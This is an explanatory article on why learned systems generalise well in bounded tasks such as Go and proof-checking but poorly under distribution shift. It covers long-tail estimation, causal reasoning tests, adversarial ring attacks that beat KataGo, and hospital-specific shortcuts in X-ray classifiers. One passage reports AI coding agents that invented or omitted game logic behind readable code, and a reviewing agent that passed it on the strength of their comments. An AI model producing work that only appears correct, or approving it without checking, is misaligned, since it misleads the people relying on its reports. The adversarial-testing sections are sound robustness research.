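# How learned systems generalise from bounded tasks to open environments

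## What learning from examples can and cannot promise

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from fitting a model to examples, or from trial and error, rather than from hand-written rules. Such systems play board games, sort photographs, answer questions, drive taxis and suggest targets to armies. Nearly every case they handle in use differs in some detail from their training data, and generalisation means performing well on these new cases.

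Learned systems often do very well where the rules are fixed and use resembles training. They are less reliable where new kinds of situation keep arising, as on public roads and in war. A popular explanation, that these systems learn only correlations and so will always fail in open settings, rests partly on solid mathematics but also goes well beyond it. Separating the supported parts from the rest requires knowing what training does.

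### Fitting a model and testing it

Suppose a company wants a program that decides whether a photograph shows a pedestrian. Its engineers collect n photographs, x₁ to xₙ, and people attach the right answers, y₁ to yₙ. The engineers then pick a family of candidate models (these days usually a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers) and a loss function ℓ, which scores how wrong an answer is. In the simplest case the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Training searches the family for the model h with the smallest average loss on the sample:

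R̂(h) = (1/n) × [ℓ(h(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(h(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(h(xₙ), yₙ)]

Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, writes the training objective of a large language model in much the same form. The input is a stretch of text, the right answer is the text that followed, and the loss is high when the model gave that text a low probability. Training by trial and error (reinforcement learning) replaces the right answers with a reward, but it still improves an average, in this case the average reward over the situations that came up in training.

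A small average loss on the training sample says little about how a model will do on new data, because a large enough model can store the answers. Engineers therefore hold back part of the data and measure the model's error on it. Suppose the model gets 5% of 10,000 held-back photographs wrong. If those photographs and the ones in later use come at random from the same source, the error rate in use lies between about 4.6% and 5.4%, with 95% confidence. This holds even if nobody understands how the model works.

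All of it hangs on the words "the same source". The technical term is distribution: everything that could turn up, together with how often each thing does. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes the standard theory as a contract under which training and test examples share one distribution, and adds that deployment often breaks it. With P for the training distribution and Q for the conditions of use, the error of a model f in use is

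R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + Δ(f)

where Δ(f) is the price of moving from P to Q. The held-back photographs estimate R_P(f). A million more photographs from P would sharpen that estimate and leave Δ(f) as uncertain as it was.

### Ways for the conditions of use to differ

Distribution shift is any difference between the statistics of the training data and those of the data the system encounters in use. Researchers classify shifts by which part of the statistics stays the same.

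Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input does not. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The night images differ in brightness and contrast, but the correct label for a pedestrian is the same.

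Label shift is a change in how common each answer is, while the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before. Suppose a program that recognises flu from symptoms catches 90% of flu cases and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. In a January clinic where half the patients have flu, 90% of the people it flags have it. In July, when one patient in a hundred has flu, only about 8% of the people it flags have it, even though flu causes the same symptoms and the program's error rates are the same.

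Concept shift is a change in the correct answer for a given input. On an empty two-lane road, drivers should keep right in Ohio and left in Kent, so a model trained only in Ohio will confidently choose the wrong side in Kent.

Real changes tend to combine these kinds of shift. Hodge and colleagues list a US car imported to Britain as an example of covariate shift, since the other vehicles, the weather and the road layouts all differ, but driving on the other side of the road is concept shift. (They also use "label shift" more loosely than Zhao does, to include the appearance of a new category.) The distinction matters because each kind of shift needs a different remedy. Once someone knows the new label frequencies, they can correct for label shift with arithmetic. Covariate shift may require only additional pictures taken at night. Under concept shift, the old answers are useless however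 many there are, and somebody has to supply new ones.

### Why no method survives every shift

Zhao gives a short proof that no learning method, however clever, can do without such repairs. Suppose some kind of situation, A, never occurs under the training distribution but does occur in use. For example, A could be an unfamiliar hand signal from a road worker, which means "stop" in one possible world and "go" in another that is otherwise identical. Because A never appears in training, the training data are the same in both worlds, and any learning method produces the same model from them. With only two possible answers, whichever one the model gives is wrong in one of the worlds, so its error rates on A across the two worlds add up to A's whole share of use. If A makes up 10% of use, then in at least one world the model errs on 5% or more of all cases, no matter how it learned or how much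 data it had.

The proof also applies to people. A driver who has never seen the signal, and knows nothing else relevant to it, can only guess. In practice drivers know a good deal that is relevant, which is partly why people often manage with a handful of examples. The proof rules out success without assumptions, but real shifts between training and use are seldom arbitrary. People have the same shape after dark, and braking distances follow the same physics in Kent as in Ohio. For any particular system, it is useful to ask which regularities hold in both training and use, and whether the model relies on those or on something else.

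A bound that Zhao takes from Ben-David and collaborators makes this more exact for yes-or-no classification:

error in use ≤ error in training conditions + ½d + λ*

The term d measures how much the disagreement among models in the chosen family changes from one set of inputs to the other, so it is small when those models cannot easily distinguish old inputs from new ones. The last term, λ*, is the lowest error, summed over both settings, that a single model can achieve. If nothing in the camera images distinguishes Ohio from Kent, λ* is large because no single rule works in both places, and making the inputs look more alike does not reduce it. Even where a good shared rule exists, training may instead produce a model that relies on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere.

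Developers of the largest current models respond mostly by widening P. They train on an enormous mixture of text, images and code before adapting the model to any particular job, and Zhao grants that this makes many target settings less unfamiliar. It also makes the boundary of P harder to find. Outsiders rarely know what the mixture contained, so a good score on a supposedly new test may mean that the model generalised or that something very similar was already in the training data.

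### Bounded tasks, open environments and drawn boundaries

A bounded task has fixed rules, a limited range of situations and a clear test of success, and feedback on it is usually easy to get. Board games have all four properties. Fixed rules prevent concept shift. A limited range lets training cover every situation, or enough of them that the rest resemble those already seen. A clear test of success means that the loss measures what people want. When feedback is easy to get, designers can produce millions of new examples exactly where the model is weak.

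An open environment is one where new kinds of situation keep arising and nobody can list them in advance. Hodge and colleagues say that moving from closed to open settings changes the engineer's job from optimising for known conditions to noticing and handling new ones.

Driving on public roads has some features of a bounded task. Traffic law is written down and changes slowly, and most trips clearly succeed if the passenger arrives, nobody gets hurt and the car breaks no rules. Ordinary driving also provides plenty of feedback, since the software can constantly check its predictions, such as where a cyclist will go, against what happens. But the range of situations is not limited, and feedback on the failures that matter most is hard to get because serious crashes are rare and nobody may stage them with real people. Simulators help, though they contain only the kinds of event that their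 builders thought of or recorded.

War zones lack nearly everything on the list. There are legal rules, but applying them takes judgement about facts that are often hidden. The opponent studies what the system detects and changes behaviour to defeat it, so the shift is partly deliberate. Feedback can be slow or absent. After a strike on the wrong building, for example, the people who chose the target may never learn of the mistake. People can also disagree about what counts as success, because a strike can destroy its target and still have been the wrong decision.

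Engineers can deal with an open environment by limiting the conditions in which a system is meant to work. For automated driving, these conditions are called the operational design domain, or ODD. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) quotes the definition in J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International: the conditions under which a system "is specifically designed to function", including limits of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. A company might specify the mapped streets of one city, below 70 km/h, with no snow. This limits what the company promises without changing the world outside, and keeping its cars within the limits prevents many shifts from happening.

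Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to distinguish failures outside a system's operational design domain (ODD) from failures inside it. A Chinese sign lies outside the ODD of a car for the European market. A rare European sign lies inside, but may appear in so few training images that the model never learns it. The model may also fail to learn a sign because the training settings that gave the best overall score worked poorly for that sign. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) calls it inherently impossible to define an ODD so completely that it describes every situation the vehicle will have to handle. Unknown situations become considerably more likely in complex surroundings such as city traffic. With no human driver to deal with them, a driverless car has to do so itself, or at least detect that something is wrong. The boundary is even weaker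 in war, because the enemy has some influence over what a system encounters, even if a commander confines it to one area or one class of object.

### The long tail

Much of what goes wrong inside a well-defined boundary belongs to the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together common, such as a ladder lying across the lane, a loose horse, or false signs put up by a film crew. A company can estimate how many such situations it has yet to see. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces this estimation problem to the work of Alan Turing and Irving J. Good at Bletchley Park, the British wartime code-breaking centre, in the 1940s.

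Suppose an operator keeps a log of oddities and sorts them by type. The log has 10,000 entries, and 3,000 types appear in it exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next oddity is of a type not yet in the log is

(number of types seen exactly once) ÷ (number of observations) = 3,000 ÷ 10,000 = 30%

If you remove one entry at random from the log of 10,000, there is a 30% chance that the other 9,999 contain nothing of its type, because 3,000 of the entries are the only one of their type. The removed entry represents the next one to arrive, so the next entry also has about a 30% chance of being a new type.

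*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) gives bounds on the error of the 30% estimate. The bias, or average error in either direction, is at most one divided by the number of observations, which is negligible here. The mean squared error is, in the worst case, about 0.62 divided by the number of observations, so with 10,000 entries the estimate is typically off by less than one percentage point. Collecting more data may bring the 30% down only slowly. If the log doubles to 20,000 entries and the one-off types grow to 5,000, a quarter of new oddities will still be of a new type.

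The 30% is a share of oddities, not of all driving. If a car meets one oddity every thousand miles, it meets a new type about every 3,300 miles, which is rare for one car but happens many times a day across a large fleet. The guarantee assumes independent observations from an unchanging distribution. A flood that produces forty strange entries in an afternoon breaks that assumption, as does expansion to a new city. The estimate also depends on how finely someone divides the logged oddities into types.

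That last point bears on the most direct application of the method to machine learning, *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026). The paper estimates how much of a system's working conditions had too few examples behind them. For wrist-worn sensors that recognise physical activities, about 95% of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples, and the figure was similar for hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code. But the hospital sample held only 275 admissions, and the sensor figure came from an especially fine division of the data. (A coarser version, which split 14 activities by tilt and intensity of movement, produced 78 states.) With so few observations and so many states, a very high figure is almost inevitable, so the 95% depends as much on how the data were divided as on the conditions the system actually faces.

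Their accounting identity is more useful. Let B be the share of situations with too little support in the data. Then

overall accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy on supported situations + B × accuracy on the rest

Suppose B is 30% and the system is 99% accurate on supported situations. If it does equally well on the rest, overall accuracy stays at 99%, but if its accuracy there drops to 50%, overall accuracy falls to about 84%. This drop involves no distribution shift, since the rare situations were already part of the distribution. A random test sample contains them in their true proportion, so its average is unbiased, but when B is small, a terrible record on rare and dangerous events hardly changes that average.

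A learned system therefore won't necessarily fail in a new type of situation. A self-driving car that has never encountered a loose horse may still brake for it as a large moving object. How well the system does depends on its accuracy in situations its training examples don't cover, and the debate over correlation and causation is largely about how high that accuracy can be.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

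A storm often follows when a barometer falls, so someone who has only watched barometers can use them to forecast. But forcing the needle down by hand brings no storm, because low air pressure produces both the reading and the weather. Someone with a causal model, which represents what produces what, can predict this without ever having seen anyone try it.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged such questions on a "ladder of causation" with three rungs, which Fokoué defines as follows. Seeing concerns P(Y | X = x), the probability of Y given that one observes X at the value x. Doing concerns P(Y | do(X = x)), the probability of Y if one sets X to x regardless of what would normally have determined it. Imagining concerns what Y would have been had X been different, given what actually happened. With made-up numbers for the barometer, the chance of a storm might be 80% given a low reading,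 but only the ordinary 10% after someone forces the needle down. One cannot detect this difference from records of readings and storms alone, because a world in which barometers caused storms could produce the same records.

Fokoué concludes that any system trained only on observations is provably confined to seeing, and puts virtually all current large language models in that class. The mathematical step is sound for data that contain only observations, but it may not apply to language models. Pearl once held a similar view but has since changed position. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, an interview with Mackenzie (2023), Pearl said that the restrictions of the ladder of causation no longer hold when the data are text, because text can contain the results of other people's experiments and their reasoning about causes. Pearl had asked ChatGPT whether a prisoner shot by two soldiers,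 who always fire on the captain's signal, would have lived if one had held fire. After some prompting, it answered correctly that the other soldier's shot would have been enough to kill the prisoner. Pearl still denied that the ChatGPT of 2023 had a causal model of its own, and expected it to need the same coaching again on a problem about inoculations with the same structure.

Experiments suggest that passive training can teach a system to do more than repeat what a text contains. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a system to imitate recordings of an expert who first experimented on five linked variables and then used the results to reach a goal. In every training example, variable D had no influence on variable E, but in the test D was the strongest influence on E. The system ran its own experiments,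 found the link and used it to earn close to the best possible reward. However, the system had to be free to intervene during the test, and an open environment such as a street is far more complex than five variables.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers systems whose decisions stay close to the best available under a large enough set of shifts. It proves that anyone who could observe such a system's decisions under all those shifts could use them to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment. The observer would mix the shifts in varying proportions, note where the preferred decision changes, and calculate the underlying probabilities from those points. The closer the system's decisions are to the best available, the more accurate the reconstruction. So a system that copes with enough kinds of change must have learned a causal model,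 whether or not its designers intended it to.

This result supports the critics' view that pure correlation is not enough for broad robustness. But it also undercuts the inference that a system trained by minimising average error knows only correlations, since the theorem does not restrict how the system learned. The theorem's conditions are demanding, however. The set of shifts is vast, and the proof covers only tasks in which the decision does not affect the relevant surroundings, such as classifying an image. This excludes driving, because a car that brakes changes what the car behind it does. *General agents contain world models* (2025) pursues a similar result for agents that act towards goals, aiming to recover the true dynamics of the environment from their behaviour.

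Researchers still disagree about whether today's large models learn causal structure, and tests have given conflicting results. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) offers the clearest negative case, a model that learned to predict the paths of planets very accurately. When the researchers trained it further on a small set of examples of the forces at work, its predictions followed a nonsensical law instead of Newton's. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which investigates the reason, notes that the failure persisted with 20 billion tokens (small units of data) of training material. Training had not produced the mechanism because the model could predict familiar orbits accurately without it.

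Results from tests posed in words are harder to interpret. Recent language models score above 90% on CLadder, a program that generates yes-or-no questions about causes. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) removed the background conditions and the description of what influences what, both of which a formal causal analysis needs. The accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. A simple classifier using surface features of the questions reached 87%. Clarke and colleagues think it most likely that the models had met CLadder questions in training and learned patterns that give away the answers. They also report that models with high CLadder scores did no better than chance on CounterBench, a similar test. High CLadder scores are therefore not evidence of causal reasoning. These findings are weaker evidence that the models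 cannot reason about causes, because a model's performance when it can rely on such patterns reveals little about what it would do without them.

Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) designed *CausalDS* to make it harder for models to succeed by matching familiar patterns. It generates new problems, each with its own story, causal structure and data table, and includes questions for which the only correct response is to decline to answer. On the tasks with right-or-wrong answers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 96.1% over three runs, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.4% and several other models scored below 75%. These results cover only about 34 tasks and combine all three rungs of the causal ladder, but a score of 96% on new problems is hard to reconcile with the claim that learned systems can only match familiar patterns. However, the stories in *CausalDS* state which variable affects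 which, whereas a car approaching a junction has to infer this from sensor data.

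## Go programs and other tasks with exact rules

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. A player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Go is a bounded task, but it has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so no program can store the best move for each one. After a few dozen moves nearly every position is new, so a program that plays well must be generalising.

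### How a program learns from its own games

The strongest Go programs learn through self-play, generating their own training data by playing both sides. David Wu, creator of the open-source program KataGo, explains the process in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A neural network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of each player's chance of winning, both of which are useless before training.

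A search then improves on the network's first guess. The program tries out a move, runs the network on the resulting position, tries a reply, and so builds up a tree of possible continuations. Each pass through the tree counts as one visit. In the usual method, the search next explores the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N ÷ (1 + n)

Here Q is the average chance of winning found so far after the move, and P is the network's probability for the move. N is the number of visits to the current position, n is how many of those visits went to the move, and the constant c controls how widely the search explores. Suppose c is 1 and N is 100. Move A has a P of 0.5, 70 visits and an average of 0.52, so it scores about 0.59. Move B has a P of 0.1, 4 visits and an average of 0.45, but it scores 0.65. The search looks at B next, even though A seems better, because it has hardly examined B.

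When the search has used all its visits, the program plays a move, normally the one with the most visits, and continues until the game ends and the rules determine the winner. Training then adjusts both of the network's outputs. If the search gave 70 of its 100 visits to move A, the network's probability for A shifts towards 70%. The estimate of winning shifts towards 1 if the player to move went on to win, and towards 0 otherwise. The network plays better with search than alone, so training gives it a stronger player to imitate. As the network improves, later searches start from better move probabilities and win estimates.

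Self-play requires no human labelling and can produce unlimited games. By November 2026, volunteers had contributed more than 106 million self-play games to KataGo's public training run.

Self-play became famous in March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), its Move 37 in the second game went against centuries of conventional wisdom, so the program was doing more than copying people. AlphaGo had started from records of human games. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes how its successor AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play alone and AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi.

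### A weak player that beats KataGo

Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested how far a real program falls short of this. They froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it.

The adversary could only place stones or pass. The researchers let it run KataGo's network on any position, but did not give it access to the network's weights. It trained against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to choose the opponent's replies, whereas a self-play program assumes that the opponent plays the way it does. An untrained adversary would have lost every game to the full-strength program, so the researchers started it against early, weak versions of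 KataGo and moved it on to stronger ones as it improved.

The first adversary won by exploiting when KataGo passed. A game of Go ends when both sides pass, and KataGo without search would pass while it was still behind under the scoring rules used in computer Go. The adversary won 99.9% of games this way, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Because this result could be dismissed as a scoring technicality, the researchers added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early. The first adversary then lost all 1,000 games, and the researchers trained a new one against the patched program.

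The new adversary was trained with 14% as much compute as KataGo and exploited a real weakness in its play. Amateur players beat the adversary easily, but it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which the researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits per move, which take more than an hour on good home hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

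The adversarial program wins by drawing KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small group, and then capturing the ring from outside. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

People can do this too. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player who co-wrote the paper, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine free stones, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used ring attacks against several other leading programs. These games show that the adversary's success did not depend on a freak sequence of moves that works against only one network.

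### What the network had learned

In these games, the adversary changed which positions came up, but the rules of Go and the correct verdict on any given position were the same as in training. This is covariate shift, a type of distribution shift, and here an opponent causes it on purpose. Self-play seldom produces large rings, because both sides have the same habits and neither has learned to aim for one. Mistakes about rings therefore have almost no effect on the average that training improves, even though they decide nearly every game against the adversary.

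Wu explains the mistake in terms of eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group alive. A group with two real eyes is safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once. Some eyes are false, meaning that the stones around them are not securely connected and the opponent can eventually break in. A good rule of thumb is that an eye is false if the opponent holds two or more of the four points diagonal to it. The rule can fail for a group that loops back on itself, because the stones around the eye may be connected through the rest of the loop, so an eye that looks false may be real. Wu thinks the network extrapolates from ordinary groups to these rare ones and gets them wrong, though nobody is entirely sure why.

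If this is right, the network learned a shortcut instead of the concept of a living group that follows from the rules. The shortcut agrees with that concept in nearly all the games the network plays against itself. The model from the first section that predicted planetary orbits without Newton's law had a similar problem. Wang and colleagues also found some sign that the network distinguishes closed rings from broken ones internally. When they compared two positions in which a single stone made the difference between a closed and a broken ring, the network's activity was fairly similar up to its 25th layer and then diverged sharply in a few channels of the 26th. So the network may detect the ring but still evaluate its consequences incorrectly.

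The contest was arguably lopsided, since no human champion has had to face an opponent that practised extensively against a frozen copy of them. People might turn out to have similar weaknesses. Wu says that looped groups confuse human players at first too. But people usually grasp the idea after a few examples and can change their play after one loss, while a program with a fixed network remains vulnerable to the same attack.

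### Attempts to close the gap

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions with a ring attack in progress. By May 2023 the original adversary had lost all 50 games against a new KataGo network that used just 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved program, raising its win rate to 47% at 4,096 visits. The adversary still used ring attacks, but of a slightly different kind.

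Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two of their own on later versions of KataGo. In one, an attacker looked for new exploits over nine rounds and the defender trained against each. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which passes information between neighbouring points, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Wu had suggested that a convolutional network might learn a local test for living groups that fails on large ones. The team attacked each defended program with adversaries trained against it. The table gives the results of the ring attacks.

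| Defended program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Program after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. One new adversary beat the program from the nine-round arms race in 81% of games at 512 visits, but in 4% at 4,096. Defending against any one fixed attack also took little compute. But each defender learned to handle only the rings it had seen, while people find the new variants no harder to deal with than the old ones.

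Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness unrelated to rings. Go forbids moves that recreate an earlier board position. Their "gift" adversary got the December 2023 program to give up two stones where this rule then prevented it from recapturing, and won 91% of games at 512 visits. The program had trained under the rule, and one of the network's inputs marks the moves that the rule makes illegal. But the rule hardly ever affects the outcome of an ordinary game, so training did little to reward the network for using that input.

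Because the transformer also failed, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play itself a likely cause, since a program that plays only against itself may never explore the positions where it is weak. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) give a reason to doubt this in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. They trained two networks on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play, and tested them on ring positions from 24 of the adversary's games. The attack succeeded against the convolutional network with a probability of about 70%. Large rings are also rare in human games, so the lack of examples may matter more than whether the games came from self-play. The other network, a hybrid of convolution and transformer, reduced the attack's probability of success to 24%. This is a real improvement, but it was measured on a fixed set of positions, and fixed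 attacks were already the easier kind to defend against.

In August 2026 KataGo switched its self-play to transformers, which are stronger than its earlier networks. The 2024 transformer did so badly, however, that the new architecture alone is little reason to expect the weakness to have gone. In an earlier conversation on the *All Things Go* podcast, adapted by Go Magic, Wu said that KataGo correctly judged the vast majority of the ring positions it had once got wrong, thanks to examples that people added by hand. But Wu called the underlying problem "still unsolved". Rings combine with other features of a fight, such as the number of free points each group has left, in too many ways for anyone to supply examples of them all.

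### When a check covers every case

The score at the end of a Go game shows exactly who won, but not whether the winner's moves were good, because a better opponent might have refuted them. Wu's work on small boards illustrates this. Mathematicians have proved the best play on a 5×5 board. On 7×7, KataGo found a few surprising moves that seem to improve on decades of human analysis by a point or two, but Wu describes the result as a very strong program's guess. On 9×9, Wu's specially trained network still gives one side about a 70% chance of winning in many positions, although each position has a definite result under perfect play.

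Mathematical proof offers a stronger kind of feedback. A billion successful tests of the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even would leave infinitely many pairs untested, but a one-line proof covers them all: if the numbers are 2m and 2n, their sum is 2(m + n). Proof-checking programs such as Lean accept an argument only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from results already proved. Once the checker accepts a proof, no adversary can find an exception to the theorem.

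A well-defined task can still be hard. Finding a mathematical proof may take specialists years, but a computer can check one mechanically if it is written in a formal language. An AI system can therefore try thousands of proofs and keep one that passes, and its developers can use the checker's result as a reward in training. In 2026, AI systems used computer-checked proofs to settle problems that had been open for decades. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, because the checker only establishes that the proof fits the statement.

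Software sometimes allows a similar check. Companies sell video games as machine code, which a program called a compiler produces from human-written source code. Hobbyists try to recover the lost source, a process called decompilation. In the strictest version, according to a passage on Simon Willison's blog, the new source must reproduce the original machine code exactly when compiled with the same compiler and settings. This used to be very difficult. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reports that one community of these hobbyists closed in October because AI had made the work too easy. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* credits this both to AI and to having an answer to check against.

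One project shows how much the check matters. *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes three months of work with AI agents on a shooting game, which Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* from 2009. In the first month, three agents rewrote about 80% of the game and a fourth reviewed their code. The rewritten game started, showed its menu and loaded maps, and its code was easy to read.

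Much of that code was wrong. The agents had invented some of the game's logic, left out other parts, and replaced simple memory lookups with a method orders of magnitude slower. The reviewing agent let these changes through, partly because it accepted the other agents' comments justifying them without comparing the code with the original. Heumann blames the lack of an objective definition of "correct". The fix was an automatic test that compares each rebuilt function with the original and returns only pass or fail. According to Tom's Hardware, 83% of the functions now match the original byte for byte.

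Heumann's team kept changing its models and set-up, so this wasn't a controlled experiment. Still, capable agents had spent a month producing readable but wrong code while every visible sign suggested success. Wrong code is much less likely to pass a byte-for-byte comparison than a check that a menu loads, because a match guarantees that the function does what the original did on every input, including inputs that no player has ever triggered. However, a compiler cannot test for style, and according to the passage on Willison's blog, good decompiled code should also look like something a developer of the period might plausibly have written.

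## Image classifiers in new hospitals and new photographs

An image classifier takes in a picture and returns a label from a fixed list. That label cannot be checked with a byte-for-byte comparison, because the right label is whatever people agree that the picture shows. Developers can only count how often the classifier matches people on some collection of pictures, and it may match them for the wrong reason. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that has to tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so the network can score very well by recognising the landscape instead of the animal, but it then fails on a cow standing on a beach.

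### Two tests with new photographs

For most of the 2010s, the standard test of image classifiers was ImageNet, a collection of Flickr photographs in 1,000 categories. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked whether classifiers' ImageNet scores held up on new pictures. They searched Flickr again for photographs from the same period. At least ten paid workers, given the same instructions as the original ImageNet workers, looked at each picture and ticked it if it showed the category in question. The team then drew 10,000 correctly labelled pictures for the new test.

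Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 percentage points on the new test, with the best classifier dropping from 82.9% to 72.2%. The drop was too large to be chance, because with 10,000 pictures the sampling error is only about one point. Repeated use of the old test did not seem to explain it either. Researchers had spent years choosing designs by their scores on the same pictures, but if this had tuned the models to those pictures, the newest and most heavily tuned models should have lost the most, and they lost slightly less than older ones. Each extra point on the old test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

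The remaining explanation was some difference between the pictures themselves. Recht and colleagues drew three test sets from the same pool, varying only how often workers had ticked the pictures. On the set where an average of 93% of workers had ticked each picture, classifiers did 2.1 points better than on the original test. At 85% they did 3.2 points worse, and at 73%, the version described above, 11.8 points worse. A detail of data collection that few people would think to report therefore moved accuracy by 14 points. It cannot be the whole explanation, because workers ticked the original pictures only 71% of the time, yet classifiers did better on them than on the 73% set. The team suggested object size, photographic filters and unusual poses as possible causes, but did not establish which was responsible.

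People seem to cope better than classifiers with new pictures. The team also rebuilt the test for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, and the classifiers' accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points. Among the pictures the classifiers found hardest, people labelled the new ones about as accurately as the old.

Photographers tend to choose ordinary views, such as a television seen from the front. To keep such regularities from giving away the answer, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues randomised the backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints in *ObjectNet*, also from 2019. The collection has 50,000 pictures in 313 categories, of which 113 also appear in ImageNet, according to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022). Classifiers performed 40–45% worse on it than on other tests. TechTalks' *Why computer vision algorithms need new benchmarks* (2019) reported that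 people generally have no trouble with the same objects, apart from a few confusing cases.

Part of that drop may have had little to do with odd angles. In a reanalysis, *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), Ali Borji objected that the classifiers were shown whole cluttered scenes, although their job is to name a single object. According to *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2021), the drop was substantially smaller when the classifiers were shown only the object. Borji's objection is fair, but the smaller drop has two possible explanations. Isolating the object tells the classifier which thing to name, and it also removes a misleading background, one of the shortcuts Barbu and colleagues wanted to expose.

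*Objaverse* (2022) comes closer to testing viewpoint alone, using three-dimensional models of objects rendered from 12 random angles on a plain background. Classifiers did much worse on a random view than on the best of the 12. Some of this gap comes from the comparison itself, since a classifier that got 30% of views right purely by luck would get at least one of 12 right about 99% of the time.

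All of these scores come from networks that are long out of date, so they illustrate the problem but don't measure how today's models handle it. A high score today on the rebuilt ImageNet pictures might also be misleading, because they have been public since 2019 and may be in training data. ObjectNet is partly protected because its licence forbids tuning a model on it and requires a one-pixel red border around any picture posted online.

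### A pneumonia detector that could recognise the hospital

Neither photograph test shows exactly which cues the classifiers relied on. A study of chest X-rays by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, gives more evidence about this. It used 112,120 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The researchers trained networks to detect pneumonia and scored them by AUC, the chance that a network rates a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

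| Source of training X-rays | New X-rays from NIH | From Mount Sinai | From both together | From Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at NIH and Mount Sinai each did significantly worse at the other site. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana, but the Indiana set contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the study could easily have missed a real drop in performance there.

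The network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on a test that mixed NIH and Mount Sinai images, but on images from either source alone it did no better than the networks trained at a single source. It had an advantage on the mixed test because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, against 1.2% of those from NIH. Mount Sinai's patients were mostly too ill to go to the radiology department, and its labelling also counted possible cases more freely. A rule that ignored the lungs and rated every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than any NIH image would do well on the mixed test.

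About 91% of the pneumonia cases in the mixed test came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia came from NIH. If each pair contains one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, a rule based only on the hospital ranks the pneumonia case first in 0.91 × 0.80, or 73%, of pairs. In another 25%, both X-rays come from the same hospital, and the rule is right half the time by chance. Together that makes about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861. Most of the apparent skill of the network that scored 0.931 could therefore be achieved without any medical knowledge.

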